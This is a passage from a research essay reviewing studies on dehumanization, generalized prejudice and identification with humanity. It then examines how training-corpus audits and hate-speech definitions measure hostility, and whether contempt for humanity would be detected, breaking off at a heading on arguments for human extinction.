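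The second study dealt with both weaknesses. Landry and colleagues surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples: Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. The Americans rated Islamic terrorists, Russian soldiers and paedophiles, and everyone else rated the other side in their own conflict. This time the researchers also measured contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, and asked participants how immoral and stupid they thought the target group was. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence in every sample. The standardized effect was .31 overall, ranging from .14 among Hindus to .40 among Ukrainians.

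Respondents who had placed a group at 70 or below also had to say whether they meant the rating literally or metaphorically, except in the Palestinian sample, where a programming error removed the question. Of these 1,180 people, 59% chose literal and 41% metaphorical. The literal group was about a fifth of all respondents in those six samples, which is a large share, although many of them were rating a wartime enemy. The literal option also required only that they believed the group was less than human "in some sense", so someone with Phillips's moral ideal in mind could choose it without being confused about biology.

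Their explanations suggest that many had something like that in mind. Respondents who meant their ratings literally often described the target as evil, or as lacking self-restraint, rationality or essential human emotions. People who give these reasons presumably think proper humans are decent, rational and capable of feeling. This is fairly good evidence of a high view of humanity, but it is indirect because Landry and colleagues did not ask what respondents thought of humankind in general.

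The third study involved 753 Americans. Some read an article and watched a video in which Russian soldiers expressed guilt about invading Ukraine, and the rest saw neither. Those who saw the material dehumanized Russian soldiers less, disliked them less, and scored 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale of support for war crimes against them. A statistical analysis attributed more of the drop in support to reduced dehumanization than to any form of reduced dislike, but the researchers had not measured which attitude changed first. The result is also compatible with much of what Over says. She warned that emphasizing a group's humanity could backfire if it drew attention to human traits such as spite or cunning, whereas these soldiers showed remorse, which makes people look better.

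Together, the three studies are good evidence that dehumanization is different from dislike, but they don't show that most people who use animal insults believe them.

### A favourable view of a smaller humanity

Someone reading "Immigrants are vermin" on a forum usually can't tell what the writer believes. If he sincerely excludes immigrants from humanity, he has a favourable view of "humans" but is wrong about who they are. If he knows that immigrants are people and hates them as rivals or criminals, he is hostile toward some humans and probably loyal to others. In either case, he has not condemned humanity as a whole.

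Manne's account makes humanity look less attractive, because it treats the capacities all humans share as a source of threat. The misogynist she describes reserves his hostility for women, even though men have the same capacities. He does not conclude, as someone else might, that everyone is dangerous.

A very high view of humanity could also make someone hostile to actual people. Kteily and Landry suggest that people judge others by their distance from an ideal human. If the ideal is demanding enough, everyone will fall short of it, and a person who notices this could become the kind of disappointed misanthrope that Swift described. Dehumanizing text gives little direct support for that conclusion, because the people who write it generally assume that their own group meets the standard.

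The more immediate danger is that a reader, or a language model, will learn to value humans but leave some of them out. Psychologists call this moral exclusion when people do it. In *Focusing on the self to humanize others*, Scatolon, Sharvit and colleagues (2023) describe it as placing groups outside the boundary within which moral considerations apply. The boundary can move, and they report that people see an outgroup as more human when someone emphasises a category that both groups belong to.

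Bayer, who kept his medical licence, claimed that the children in his hospital were not human and that he had therefore not committed a crime against humanity. He could make this claim without disputing that such crimes were wrong. A model that had learned the word "human" from people like him could sincerely endorse every general statement about the value of human life. Developers who asked it only whether human lives matter would get a reassuring answer, so they would also have to ask about specific groups, such as disabled infants, Roma families and enemy soldiers.

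## Are people who dislike other groups also the ones who dislike humanity?

A person can despise foreigners and still think well of humankind, but most people who dislike other groups may also have a low opinion of people in general. Psychologists can test this by asking the same individuals how they view particular groups and how they view humanity as a whole.

Sullivan and Adelson (1954), in *Ethnocentrism and misanthropy*, took 29 statements from existing scales of ethnic prejudice and replaced the minority in each with "people", "most people" or "humans". To give an invented example, "Members of this minority will cheat you if they can" would become "Most people will cheat you if they can". They measured each participant's misanthropy by agreement with the rewritten statements, then compared that score with the participant's score on a 20-item scale of general ethnic intolerance.

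The intolerance scale came from a group of researchers in California, including Theodor Adorno, who had studied the authoritarian personality. According to Bergquist's *The Authoritarian Personality I*, Sullivan and Adelson suspected that it really measured a generalized hatred of mankind. If so, people with high scores would have disliked almost any minority the researchers had named.

The two scores correlated at .43, or .53 after a correction for unreliability. Questionnaires measure attitudes imperfectly, since people misread a statement or answer differently on a bad day, and this noise makes two traits look less related than they are. A scale's reliability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how free it is from such noise. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

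corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

The corrected correlation of .53 estimates how closely the two traits would correlate if both scales were perfectly reliable. It is the observed correlation of .43 divided by about .81, the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Two scales with reliabilities of .81 each would give that divisor.

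The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for, is about 18% before the correction and 28% after it. If both traits follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .43 means that about 64% of people with above-average prejudice also have above-average misanthropy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Bergquist reports that Sullivan and Adelson took a "middle position", in which misanthropy was clearly associated with ethnic attitudes, but too weakly to show that prejudice was just misanthropy or that people picked the minorities they hated at random.

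### Whether some people simply agree with everything

Some of the correlation might come from people who tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. If nearly all the statements on both scales were hostile, these people would look both bigoted and misanthropic.

Bergquist describes two attempts from the 1950s to measure this habit, which psychologists call acquiescence. Both concerned the F scale, the California group's measure of authoritarian attitudes. Cohn found a correlation of .41 between F scale scores and a tendency to answer "yes" on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Bass wrote statements that contradicted those on the F scale and found that some people tended to agree with both. He estimated that acquiescence accounted for about three quarters of the scale's reliable variance and authoritarian content for a quarter.

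Suppose the misanthropy and intolerance scales had only acquiescence in common. If each correlated with it at .41, as in Cohn's result, they would correlate with each other at only .41 × .41, or about .17. But if acquiescence made up three quarters of the reliable variance in each, as in Bass's estimate, their corrected correlation would be .75, which is higher than the .53 that Sullivan and Adelson obtained. So acquiescence could explain a modest part of their result or all of it, depending on which estimate applies to these scales. People may agree more readily with the F scale's sweeping generalizations about society than with insults about a minority, so both estimates may be too high here.

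*Tolerating the "doubting Thomas"* (Hughes, Grossmann and Cohen, 2015) avoids most of this problem because it didn't use agree-or-disagree statements. The study, which examined prejudice against atheists, recruited 306 American Protestants, American Jews and Indian Hindus online. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward atheists, several other groups and "people in general" on a scale from 0 to 100. Negative feelings toward atheists and toward people in general correlated at .30, meaning that one accounted for about 9% of the variation in the other. This correlation is weaker than the 1954 result, but it involved only one target group, which not everyone in the sample would have regarded as an outgroup.

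Hughes and colleagues reversed the scores so that higher numbers meant more negative feelings. The average was 47 for atheists and 34 for people in general. Someone whose hostility to atheists was one standard deviation above average would have given atheists a score of about 68. With a correlation of .30, that person would be expected to give people in general a score of about 40, which is still on the favourable side of the midpoint. People who disliked atheists therefore tended to like humanity somewhat less than others did, but most of them probably still liked it.

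Protestants were more negative about atheists than Jews and Hindus were. This difference shrank only slightly when Hughes and colleagues adjusted for feelings about people in general, so a general coldness toward people explained little of it.

There is also a logical reason to expect some correlation. Someone who thinks most people are dishonest should, to be consistent, agree that most members of a minority are dishonest too. He would then score as prejudiced on a prejudice scale, even if he thought no worse of the minority than of his own group. A correlation therefore cannot distinguish misanthropes who agree with negative statements about any group from bigots whose contempt has spread to everyone.

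### Which prejudices go together

People who are hostile to one group tend to be hostile to others as well. Psychologists call this pattern generalized prejudice, and have studied it far more than whether such people also dislike humanity as a whole. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Robin Bergh calls it a "package deal". Anti-Semitic people, for instance, also tend to be anti-Muslim, and to look down on people who are old, overweight, gay or Black.

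Most research on generalized prejudice covered only groups with low standing in society, so what looks like a dislike of people in general may be a dislike of those groups. Researchers who ask only about immigrants, gay people and the poor cannot tell someone who dislikes everyone from someone who dislikes only these groups.

Bergh and Brandt (2021), in *Mapping principal dimensions of prejudice in the United States*, therefore chose their groups differently. They used about 40 groups that Americans in earlier research had named spontaneously when asked what types of people their society distinguishes. Participants rated how warm or cold they felt toward each group. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds sets of ratings that rise and fall together.

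Prejudices fell into three main factors. The broadest was prejudice against marginalized groups, such as Muslims, Black people, the poor, gay men and lesbians. It also included prejudice against Jews and Asians, although Americans stereotype both as successful. The second was prejudice against privileged and conservative groups, including upper-class people, "jocks" and Republicans. The third concerned unconventional groups, such as atheists and Democrats. It also included attitudes toward Christians, but in the opposite direction, so people who liked atheists tended to be colder toward Christians.

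Dislike of humanity could hardly produce that third pattern, because a misanthrope should be cold toward both atheists and Christians. Bergh writes that people tend to like one or the other and rarely both. Participants with more empathic concern and openness to new experience felt warmer toward marginalized groups and colder toward privileged and conservative ones. These results come from questionnaires and online samples, but Bergh notes that researchers have also found that prejudices against marginalized groups tend to occur together in nationally representative samples in the United States, Germany, Sweden and New Zealand.

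How closely prejudices go together can also change with politics. Dolan (2025), in *Political conservatism increasingly linked to generalized prejudice in the United States*, reports research that found that prejudices against different marginalized groups had become more closely linked to each other, and more aligned with political views, over two decades. It seems unlikely that Americans' opinion of humanity as a whole changed in parallel.

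Some people may dislike nearly every group. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) reports that Bergh and Brandt found some evidence of a general negativity component, labelled "misanthropy", across a large and varied set of groups. The label has a narrower meaning here than in philosophy. People who score high on this component give low ratings to many kinds of people, but some of them may give low ratings to anything they are asked to rate.

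*Who is prejudiced, and toward whom?* (Crawford and Brandt, 2019) combined four samples with 7,543 participants and covered a wide variety of groups. People low in agreeableness, the trait of being kind and cooperative, were more prejudiced across the board. The correlation between agreeableness and broad prejudice was −.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in broad prejudice. Openness was almost unrelated to it (−.03). *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2019) reports an initial finding that disagreeable people did not give worse ratings to nonhumans such as robots and frogs. If this holds up, some people are colder toward other humans in particular, and not just harsh raters.

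Perceived conflict over values and perceived threat also predicted prejudice toward a wide range of groups. A devout Christian and a militant atheist may dislike each other because they see their values as conflicting, without having any complaint about humans in general.

### Looking down on one's own group

*Generalized Prejudice* (Bergh and Brandt, 2022) discusses research that challenges the idea that generalized prejudice is a preference for "us" over "them". In 2016, Bergh and other researchers found that personality traits did not predict bias against an outgroup when the two groups had equal power and status. They also found that women and overweight people with high levels of generalized prejudice devalued their own groups. Bergh says in the SPSP article that racist women are typically also sexist, but toward women rather than men.

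Some prejudiced people have little loyalty to their own group, so such loyalty cannot always be what keeps hatred of particular groups from becoming misanthropy. A woman who looks down on women and Black people may instead admire those at the top of the social order. She is then hostile to a large part of humanity, possibly including herself, because she believes some humans are better than others, a belief that a misanthrope who condemned everyone equally would not share.

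### Prejudice and the belief that humans should rule nature

Some people rank species as well as human groups. They believe that humans rank above other animals and are entitled to rule nature, a view called human supremacy belief. If prejudiced people generally thought poorly of humankind, they might be less likely to hold this view.

Jaeger tested the connection with 2008 European Values Survey data from 56,759 respondents in 46 countries. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that "humans were meant to rule over nature" on a four-point scale. They also picked out the groups they would not like to have as neighbours from a list of fifteen, including immigrants, Jews, heavy drinkers and large families.

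Respondents who did not want a neighbour of another race agreed more strongly that humans should rule (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.33). If half of the respondents without this prejudice agreed with the statement, an odds ratio of 1.28 would mean that about 56% of those with it agreed. Jaeger also counted how many of ten marginalized groups each person rejected, and how many of all fifteen groups. For an increase of one standard deviation in these counts, the odds ratios were 1.14 and 1.11, respectively. All three associations shrank a little but remained after he adjusted for sex, age, education, income, religiosity and political orientation.

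The association for all fifteen groups came mainly from the marginalized ones. When Jaeger counted only rejections of the other groups (left-wing extremists, right-wing extremists, large families, Christians and heavy drinkers), he found no significant association. This fits the idea of a ranking better than a general aversion to people, although hostility to Christians, taken alone, was associated with human supremacy belief.

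Earlier research supports the same explanation. Jaeger describes studies by Dhont and colleagues in which people who cared less about animals were also more prejudiced against immigrants and ethnic minorities. The association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to stand above others. Jackson found that part of the association remained. The European survey did not measure social dominance orientation, so Jaeger could not test this explanation himself.

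Jaeger's study supports only a modest conclusion. It measured belief in human supremacy with a single statement, which did not mention whether humans are good, kind or worth preserving. A person could think that humans were meant to rule nature and that they have done it disgracefully. The words "meant to" may also suggest God's plan, and religious respondents did agree more often, although adjusting for religiosity did not remove the association. Not wanting a drug addict next door may reflect worry about burglary more than contempt. The data are only from Europe in 2008, and the associations are small. Jaeger found similarly small associations in a second study of 1,566 Dutch people, in which those more prejudiced against immigrants tended to have more favourable attitudes to meat production (a correlation of .22) and less discomfort about it (−.17).

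Even so, the result counts slightly against the idea that bigots are mostly misanthropes. The philosopher David Cooper based his case against humankind largely on how people treat animals, and respondents with more racial prejudice seem, if anything, less likely to be persuaded by it.

### Feeling close to people all over the world

Researchers have measured positive attitudes toward humanity more thoroughly than negative ones. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012), in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, introduced the Identification With All Humanity Scale. Respondents answer the same nine questions about people in their community, people in their country and people all over the world. The questions include how close they feel to each group and how often they call it "we". Hagel, Trutzenberg and Eid (2022), in *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity*, explain that the answers about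 the whole world usually divide into two parts, a sense of belonging with people everywhere and concern for them, such as wanting to help when they are in need.

People who identify more with all humanity tend to be less prejudiced. Hagel and colleagues report that this identification usually correlates at −.30 to −.60 with generalized prejudice, authoritarianism and social dominance orientation. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* (Hamer and McFarland, 2023) reports that people who identify more with humanity are also less inclined to dehumanize outgroups and less hostile to Muslims.

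Hamer and McFarland surveyed 313 students in Kentucky and a representative sample of 1,000 Polish adults. They scored identification with humanity in two ways. The "raw" score is the average of a person's answers about people all over the world. The "pure" score is the part of the raw score that the person's attachment to community and country does not predict. The two scores had the following correlations with three measures of prejudice and what usually accompanies it.

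| | US students, raw | US students, pure | Polish adults, raw | Polish adults, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentrism (here, unfavourable attitudes toward other groups) | −.30 | −.41 | −.16 | −.24 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | −.13 | −.32 | −.04 | −.19 |
| Social dominance orientation | −.31 | −.41 | −.10 | −.04 |

Authoritarians, who value obedience and tradition, care less about humanity than others do by the pure score, but by the raw score the difference is small in the United States and nearly disappears in Poland. A person can get a low pure score by being very attached to her own country while caring an ordinary amount about everybody else, so the pure score partly measures whether people put humanity ahead of their own group. The raw score comes closer to measuring how people feel about humanity itself. Its correlation with ethnocentrism was only −.30 among the students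 and −.16 among the Poles, accounting for about 9% and 3% of the variation.

The Polish figure is better evidence about ordinary adults, but the researchers measured ethnocentrism with only three questions, so measurement error may have weakened the figure.

A low score on this scale can also reflect indifference rather than misanthropy. The lowest answer to the question about closeness is "not at all", which someone could choose because he hates people in distant countries or because he never thinks about them. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* describes identification with all humanity as more than an absence of prejudice. If that is right, there should be people who feel no hostility toward any group but still feel little for humanity, and no measure of hostility would identify them.

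People who feel warmly about humanity can still treat particular groups badly. *At the roots of attribution of human rights to migrants* mentions a minority of studies in which ideas about shared humanity made things worse. In one, seeing humanity as benevolent helped perpetrators justify the harm they had done, while they continued to think badly of their victims.

### From the author to the text

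Hostility toward particular groups and a low regard for humanity tend to occur together, but neither reliably predicts the other. In the two studies that asked about dislike of people in general, it correlated with prejudice at .43 and .30. The link between prejudice and weak identification with all humanity varies more, from .16 for the raw score among Polish adults to as much as .60 in the range that Hagel and colleagues give for prejudice and its usual correlates. Even a correlation of .60 leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained. A bigot is somewhat more likely than other people to have a low opinion of humanity, but his bigotry would be a poor basis for predicting that he hates it.

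A pattern found among individuals may also not hold among countries. Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WEIRD societies*, compared identification with humanity across 45 countries, using data from 9,807 people. They expected it to be weaker in countries with traditional values and strong loyalty to family and other close groups, but it was stronger there. India, South Africa and Ghana had the highest scores. This national pattern is the opposite of what one would predict from the belief that loyalty to one's own group reduces concern for humanity. It does not contradict the results from Kentucky and Poland, because differences between countries and differences between people within a country can have separate causes.

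These survey findings apply even less directly to sentences than to countries. A man who despises both immigrants and humankind may write a comment that attacks only immigrants, and readers would learn very little from it about his opinion of humankind. Some people who write hostile comments don't even hold the attitude they express, because they are trolling or writing a character. The survey correlations also come from students, online volunteers and national samples, and they may differ among the minority of people who post hateful comments.

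A language model trained on the man's comment about immigrants is given only text. It could learn that hostility toward a group and hostility toward humanity tend to go together if his other writing also attacked people in general and the model could connect the two pieces of writing, for instance because both appeared in the same thread. Researchers could then look for the misanthropy directly in the text instead of inferring it from his remarks about immigrants. Only experiments on models can settle whether a model's own hostilities share a common factor, as people's partly do.

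## What do corpus audits count as hostility, and would contempt for humanity register?

A corpus audit estimates how much of a given kind of content a training corpus contains. Because a corpus can contain billions of web pages, auditors run a detector over a random sample and report the share of pages it flags. The detector may be a list of offensive words, a classifier (a model trained on human-labelled examples), or a large language model with written instructions. In each case, somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as hostile, and toward whom.

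### From a sample of pages to a percentage

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) audited three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned-up collections of web text. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) explain in *Toxicity of the Commons* that C4's makers removed every page containing a word from a list of obscenities, while FineWeb's makers removed pages from blacklisted addresses.

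The Microsoft researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to label the pages for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, the model classified a page as promoting the harm, discussing it or doing neither. An encyclopedia's history of American riots, for example, discusses violence without promoting it.

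| Corpus | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses hate or violence | Promotes any of the five harms | Discusses any of the five harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber pages that promote it by about six to one in Common Crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb, although a news report that discusses hatred may quote it at length. C4's word filter doesn't seem to have lowered the share of pages that promote hate or violence. This may be partly because Common Crawl has more shopping sites than C4, which reduces the share of every other kind of page in Common Crawl.

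The category is also broader than hate speech. It includes promoting racial or ethnic hatred, endorsing terrorism, and running targeted harassment campaigns. A page that praised a bombing would count even if it never mentioned an ethnic group.

Mendu and colleagues checked the labels against those of two experts on a test set of 491 pages. The experts agreed with 73% of the model's labels for promoting hate or violence (precision 0.73), and the model found 61% of the pages the experts labeled that way (recall 0.61). The researchers attribute the low scores to pages that only report someone else's hateful statement or violent act.

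If the same error rates held for the whole sample, one could correct the result like this:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

For C4 and FineWeb, that gives 0.3% × 0.73 / 0.61, or about 0.36%. But the error rates may well differ in the whole sample. The experts put 43 of the 491 test pages, almost 9%, in this category. Precision tends to fall when real cases are rarer, because there are more harmless pages to flag by mistake. On the other hand, most web pages are probably easier to judge than the test pages, which the researchers chose largely because they touched on harmful topics. The true share is probably still below 1%. Even if every flag were correct, the model would have to miss 70% of the real cases for the share to reach 1%.

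### Why an earlier audit found about twenty times as much

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, estimated that hate speech appeared on about 4% to 5% of Common Crawl pages. They ran three detectors on 5.8 million pages from a crawl made in late 2020. HateSonar, a fairly simple classifier trained on tweets and forum posts, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on posts from Twitter and Reddit, flagged 5.24%. A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%.

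The last of these three results depends heavily on a threshold, so its similarity to the other two does little to confirm them. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page only if it contained at least three terms from the list. Requiring one term would have flagged 17.78% of pages, and requiring ten would have flagged only 1.16%. The detectors also found different instances of hate speech, even though their totals were similar.

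Part of the gap between the two audits comes from what they counted. Many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence toward particular ethnic groups. HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy, in which some participants may have been arguing against it. Mendu and colleagues would have classified many of these pages as sexual content or as discussion. But the Common Crawl pages they found that either promote or discuss hate or violence total only 1.4%. Harmful sexual content, which they found on 2.2% of Common Crawl pages, could explain some of the remaining difference.

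False alarms probably explain much of the rest. Luccioni and Viviano did not report precision or recall, so we don't know how often their detectors were right. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) gives some reason to suspect false alarms. It tested hate-speech detectors on 3,728 short, purpose-written cases, including harmless ones that closely resemble hateful ones. One detector was trained on tweets labelled for a 2017 study by Davidson and colleagues, which HateSonar is also based on. It correctly classified 76% of the hateful cases but only 36% of the harmless ones. It labelled 73% of the sentences that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it as hateful.

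These sentences were deliberately difficult, so a detector should make fewer mistakes on ordinary web pages. But if it wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless pages, it would still give an estimate of 4% hate speech for a corpus that had none.

A later paper on image datasets, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), cites 4.02% to 5.24% as Common Crawl's hate speech "content level". It would be more accurate to call this the share of pages that two detectors flagged.

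### Whether hostile text is abundant

In a newer audit, *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) used four language models to look for extremist speech in 200,000 documents from Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo language models. They gave the models three definitions of extremism, one at a time. The number of documents flagged as extremist ranged from 195 to 1,356, depending on the model and the definition.

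The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o mini, recheck everything the first four had flagged. It confirmed between 150 and 286 documents for each combination, a much narrower range. Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the confirmed texts and judged that ten were extremist and another six were hate speech. Four were news articles. Since about half of the confirmed texts seemed to be extremist or hate speech, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that the sample contained about 100 such documents, or one in 2,000. They consider this a lower bound, because nobody rechecked the documents the first models had rejected.

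Dolma has about five billion documents, not counting computer code, so even a rate of one in 2,000 (0.05%) would mean about 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. Nikolaev and Mattheis are more cautious and say there would be hundreds of thousands even if they had overcounted by a factor of ten.

Whether hostile text is "abundant" therefore depends on whether it is measured by share or by amount. By Mendu and colleagues' figure, someone who read ten random Common Crawl pages a day would come across one that promotes hate or violence about every seven weeks. A training corpus of billions of pages would still contain millions of such pages. The argument from hateful text is correct that training corpora contain a great deal of hostility, but these audits don't support the idea that most of the text in them is hostile.

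Corpus audits probably miss some milder contempt, such as a condescending remark about women in an otherwise ordinary recipe blog. A lower threshold for hostility would produce higher figures. Arnett and colleagues audited public-domain books and newspapers, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using a scale from 0 to 3. A text could score 1 for merely implying a biased belief about a group, and 3 for openly promoting hatred. Generally, fewer than 5% of texts scored above 0 for any one kind of bias, such as racial or religious bias. Scores for violence were higher, partly because the scoring model flagged almost any description of a violent event.

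All of these percentages are also shares of documents, so a long, hateful forum thread counts the same as a one-line product description, even though the thread gives a model much more text to learn from.

### Who can be a target of hate speech

These figures don't measure how much of the hostility is aimed at humanity, because hate-speech detectors are usually designed to find abuse of particular groups. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of its members because they belong to it. Protected groups are those defined by characteristics such as race, religion, sex, disability or national origin. Although every human has some of these characteristics, an attack on humankind doesn't single anyone out by them, so it doesn't meet this definition.

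Limiting hate speech to attacks on protected groups is sensible for its purpose. HateCheck's list of protected characteristics broadly follows British, American and European equality law, and people don't face housing discrimination for being human. But the limit means that even extremely hostile statements about humanity don't count as hate speech. HateCheck labels "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful because artists are not a protected group. By the same rule, "Humans are parasites" would be non-hateful too.

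A detector may not follow the rule, however. HateCheck includes 62 cases that abuse unprotected groups such as artists and capitalists. Two models trained on tweets wrongly labeled 65% and 40% of these cases hateful, and Google's Perspective wrongly labeled 37%. Only SiftNinja, a commercial detector, got nearly all of them right, but it also missed 91% of the hateful sentences, apparently because it flagged very little of anything. An audit that used one of the other three might therefore count some contempt for humanity by mistake, in which case improving the detector would make misanthropy harder to find.

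Many instructions for human annotators also limit the hateful label to attacks on particular groups. *AHA-Memes* (2026), which introduces a collection of Arabic memes, tells annotators to label a meme "Not-Hateful" if it is insulting but does not target a protected category. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) tells annotators not to mark derogatory posts as hateful unless the target has some connection to a protected group. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) required annotators to decide whether each attack was directed at a specific group of people, and reports that they found this criterion controversial.

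Companies that moderate online content draw similar lines. Meta's policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, *Hateful conduct*, forbids comparing people to insects, rats or bacteria on the basis of a protected characteristic or their immigration status. It concerns attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", and a moderator might well consider "humanity" a concept. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation tool, also ties hate to characteristics such as race and religion. But it has a separate category for harassment of "any target", and gives abuse of chess players as an example. Abuse of humans in general could presumably belong there as well.

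### Where contempt for humanity would end up

Even datasets that record whom each hostile text is about may not distinguish contempt for humanity from hostility toward particular groups. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has labels for 39,565 social media posts and, according to *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), describes targets by seven attributes, such as race and gender. In *HateXplain* (2020), annotators choose from a list of target groups that includes men and women. An annotator could select both for "I hate people", but a researcher would then find it hard to tell this post from one that insulted men and women separately.

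*THOS* (2023), a dataset of 8,282 tweets, defines hate more broadly, to cover any targeted individual or group. Its main target labels are ethnicity or race, religion, country of origin, political groups, individuals and "other". A tweet about humanity would probably go under "other", along with every other target the researchers had not anticipated. *K-HATERS* (2023), which covers Korean news comments, rates offensiveness toward seven kinds of target, including politics and jobs. It also marks comments directed at individuals or unspecified groups, which is where an annotator might put an attack on everybody. Both datasets could contain misanthropy, but no one could count it separately using their labels.

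Researchers who look for dehumanizing language have a similar difficulty. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) lists keywords for religious, ethnic and sexual groups, along with animal words such as "vermin" and "cockroach". A search that required a word from one of the group lists would miss "Humans are vermin". The examples for annotators are broader, though, and include "All men are stupid sheep" and an insult saying that one person looks like a monkey.

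*A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) uses a method that would be easier to adapt. It represents words as vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program calculates from the contexts in which the words appear. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers then compare the vector **g** for a social group with a vector **v** for the concept of vermin:

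similarity = (**g** · **v**) / (|**g**| |**v**|)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and a high value suggests that writers associate the group with vermin. The same calculation could be done with the vector for "humans", but the result would be hard to interpret, because writers who explain how rats spread diseases to humans use both words in the same context without any contempt for humans.

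The definitions of extremism that Nikolaev and Mattheis used could more easily cover misanthropy, because they don't mention protected groups. One, adapted from the extremism researcher J. M. Berger, requires the writer to believe that an ingroup can succeed or survive only through hostile action against an outgroup. A misanthrope who wants to rid the Earth of humans might fit if we count other animals as his ingroup, though this is a stretch. Another, taken from the British government, covers any ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights and freedoms. A manifesto in favour of killing everyone would clearly qualify.

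Mattheis derived her categories, which included right-wing extremism, left-wing extremism and hatred of an outgroup, from the 30 texts themselves. She would presumably have added one for hatred of humankind if it had been prominent in any of them, but 30 texts are far too few to show that misanthropic extremism is rare.

### Five sentences and three definitions

The table below applies three of these definitions to five invented sentences. The entries are interpretations of the published wording, and a classifier might well label the sentences differently.

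| Sentence | Hate speech, as Röttger and colleagues define it | OpenAI's moderation categories | The British definition of extremism used by Nikolaev and Mattheis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are vermin." | Yes | Hate, if "nationality" covers immigrants | Unclear: hateful, but with no stated aim |
| "Humans are vermin." | No | Harassment, if humankind is a "target" | Unclear: hateful, but with no stated aim |
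| "I hate everyone." | No | Perhaps harassment | No |
| "Humanity should stop having children and die out peacefully, because life involves too much suffering." | No | Probably none | Probably not |
| "We humans never learn." | No | None | No |

Only the sentence about immigrants is hate speech by Röttger and colleagues' definition, so an audit using that definition would leave out "Humans are vermin". The British definition treats the two sentences alike because it depends on what the writer wants to do to other people, not on who they are.

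Simply removing the requirement of a protected group would be a mistake, as "I hate everyone" illustrates. Taken literally, it is the most sweeping statement of hatred in the table, but people mostly write such things after a bad day at work. An audit that counted them all as misanthropy would greatly exaggerate how much of it there is.

The argument for extinction has the opposite problem. Its author wants there to be no more humans, an outcome few racists would welcome, but the sentence contains no insult, threat or expression of hatred, and may come from compassion. A detector trained to recognise abuse would probably not flag even a long version of it. The British definition might apply if the author wanted to forbid people to have children, since that would take away a basic freedom, but the author only recommends that they stop.

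"We humans never learn" is a mild negative judgement of humankind, and the writer accepts a share of the blame. Someone could write it at the end of an essay about preventing the next war.

An auditor who wanted to measure contempt for humanity would need to ask about it directly, but could use an existing method. Nikolaev and Mattheis gave each model a definition of extremism and a document, and asked for a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No". The auditor could replace that definition with a description of misanthropy and run the same procedure on the same documents. They would still have to decide whether the description should cover only hatred of humankind, or also calm arguments that humans are bad or would be better off extinct. It would be best to count the hatred and the arguments separately.

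## What does written text say about humanity as a whole?

No one appears to have published a measurement of stance toward humanity across a training corpus. The nearest equivalent is a study of text written by language models. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined posts by "Chirpers", language-model agents that each have a backstory and post in a community of other agents. The study used GPT-4o mini to score each post about humans as positive (+1), negative (−1) or neutral (0), then averaged the scores for each agent. The averages formed two clear clusters, one near −1 and the other near +1. Posts about humans showed less joy than posts in general and slightly more anger, disgust and fear, but also more optimism.

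Some of the clustering could come from agents that rarely mentioned humans, because an agent with one such post can only score −1, 0 or +1. The agents also write in character, so a negative score may just reflect a gloomy backstory.

Scoring web pages in this way would be more informative than measuring the general tone of sentences about people. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) measured tone for particular groups by classifying sentences in training corpora as positive, negative or neutral and looking separately at those containing words related to topics such as Muslims. "Humanity" could easily be added to the word lists, but a sentence's tone can differ from its writer's attitude toward people. For example, "The earthquake killed thousands of people" is a negative sentence, but its writer presumably thinks that people matter.

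Until someone does such an audit, the evidence is mostly examples, which can show that a kind of text exists but not how common it is.

### Arguments that humans should die out

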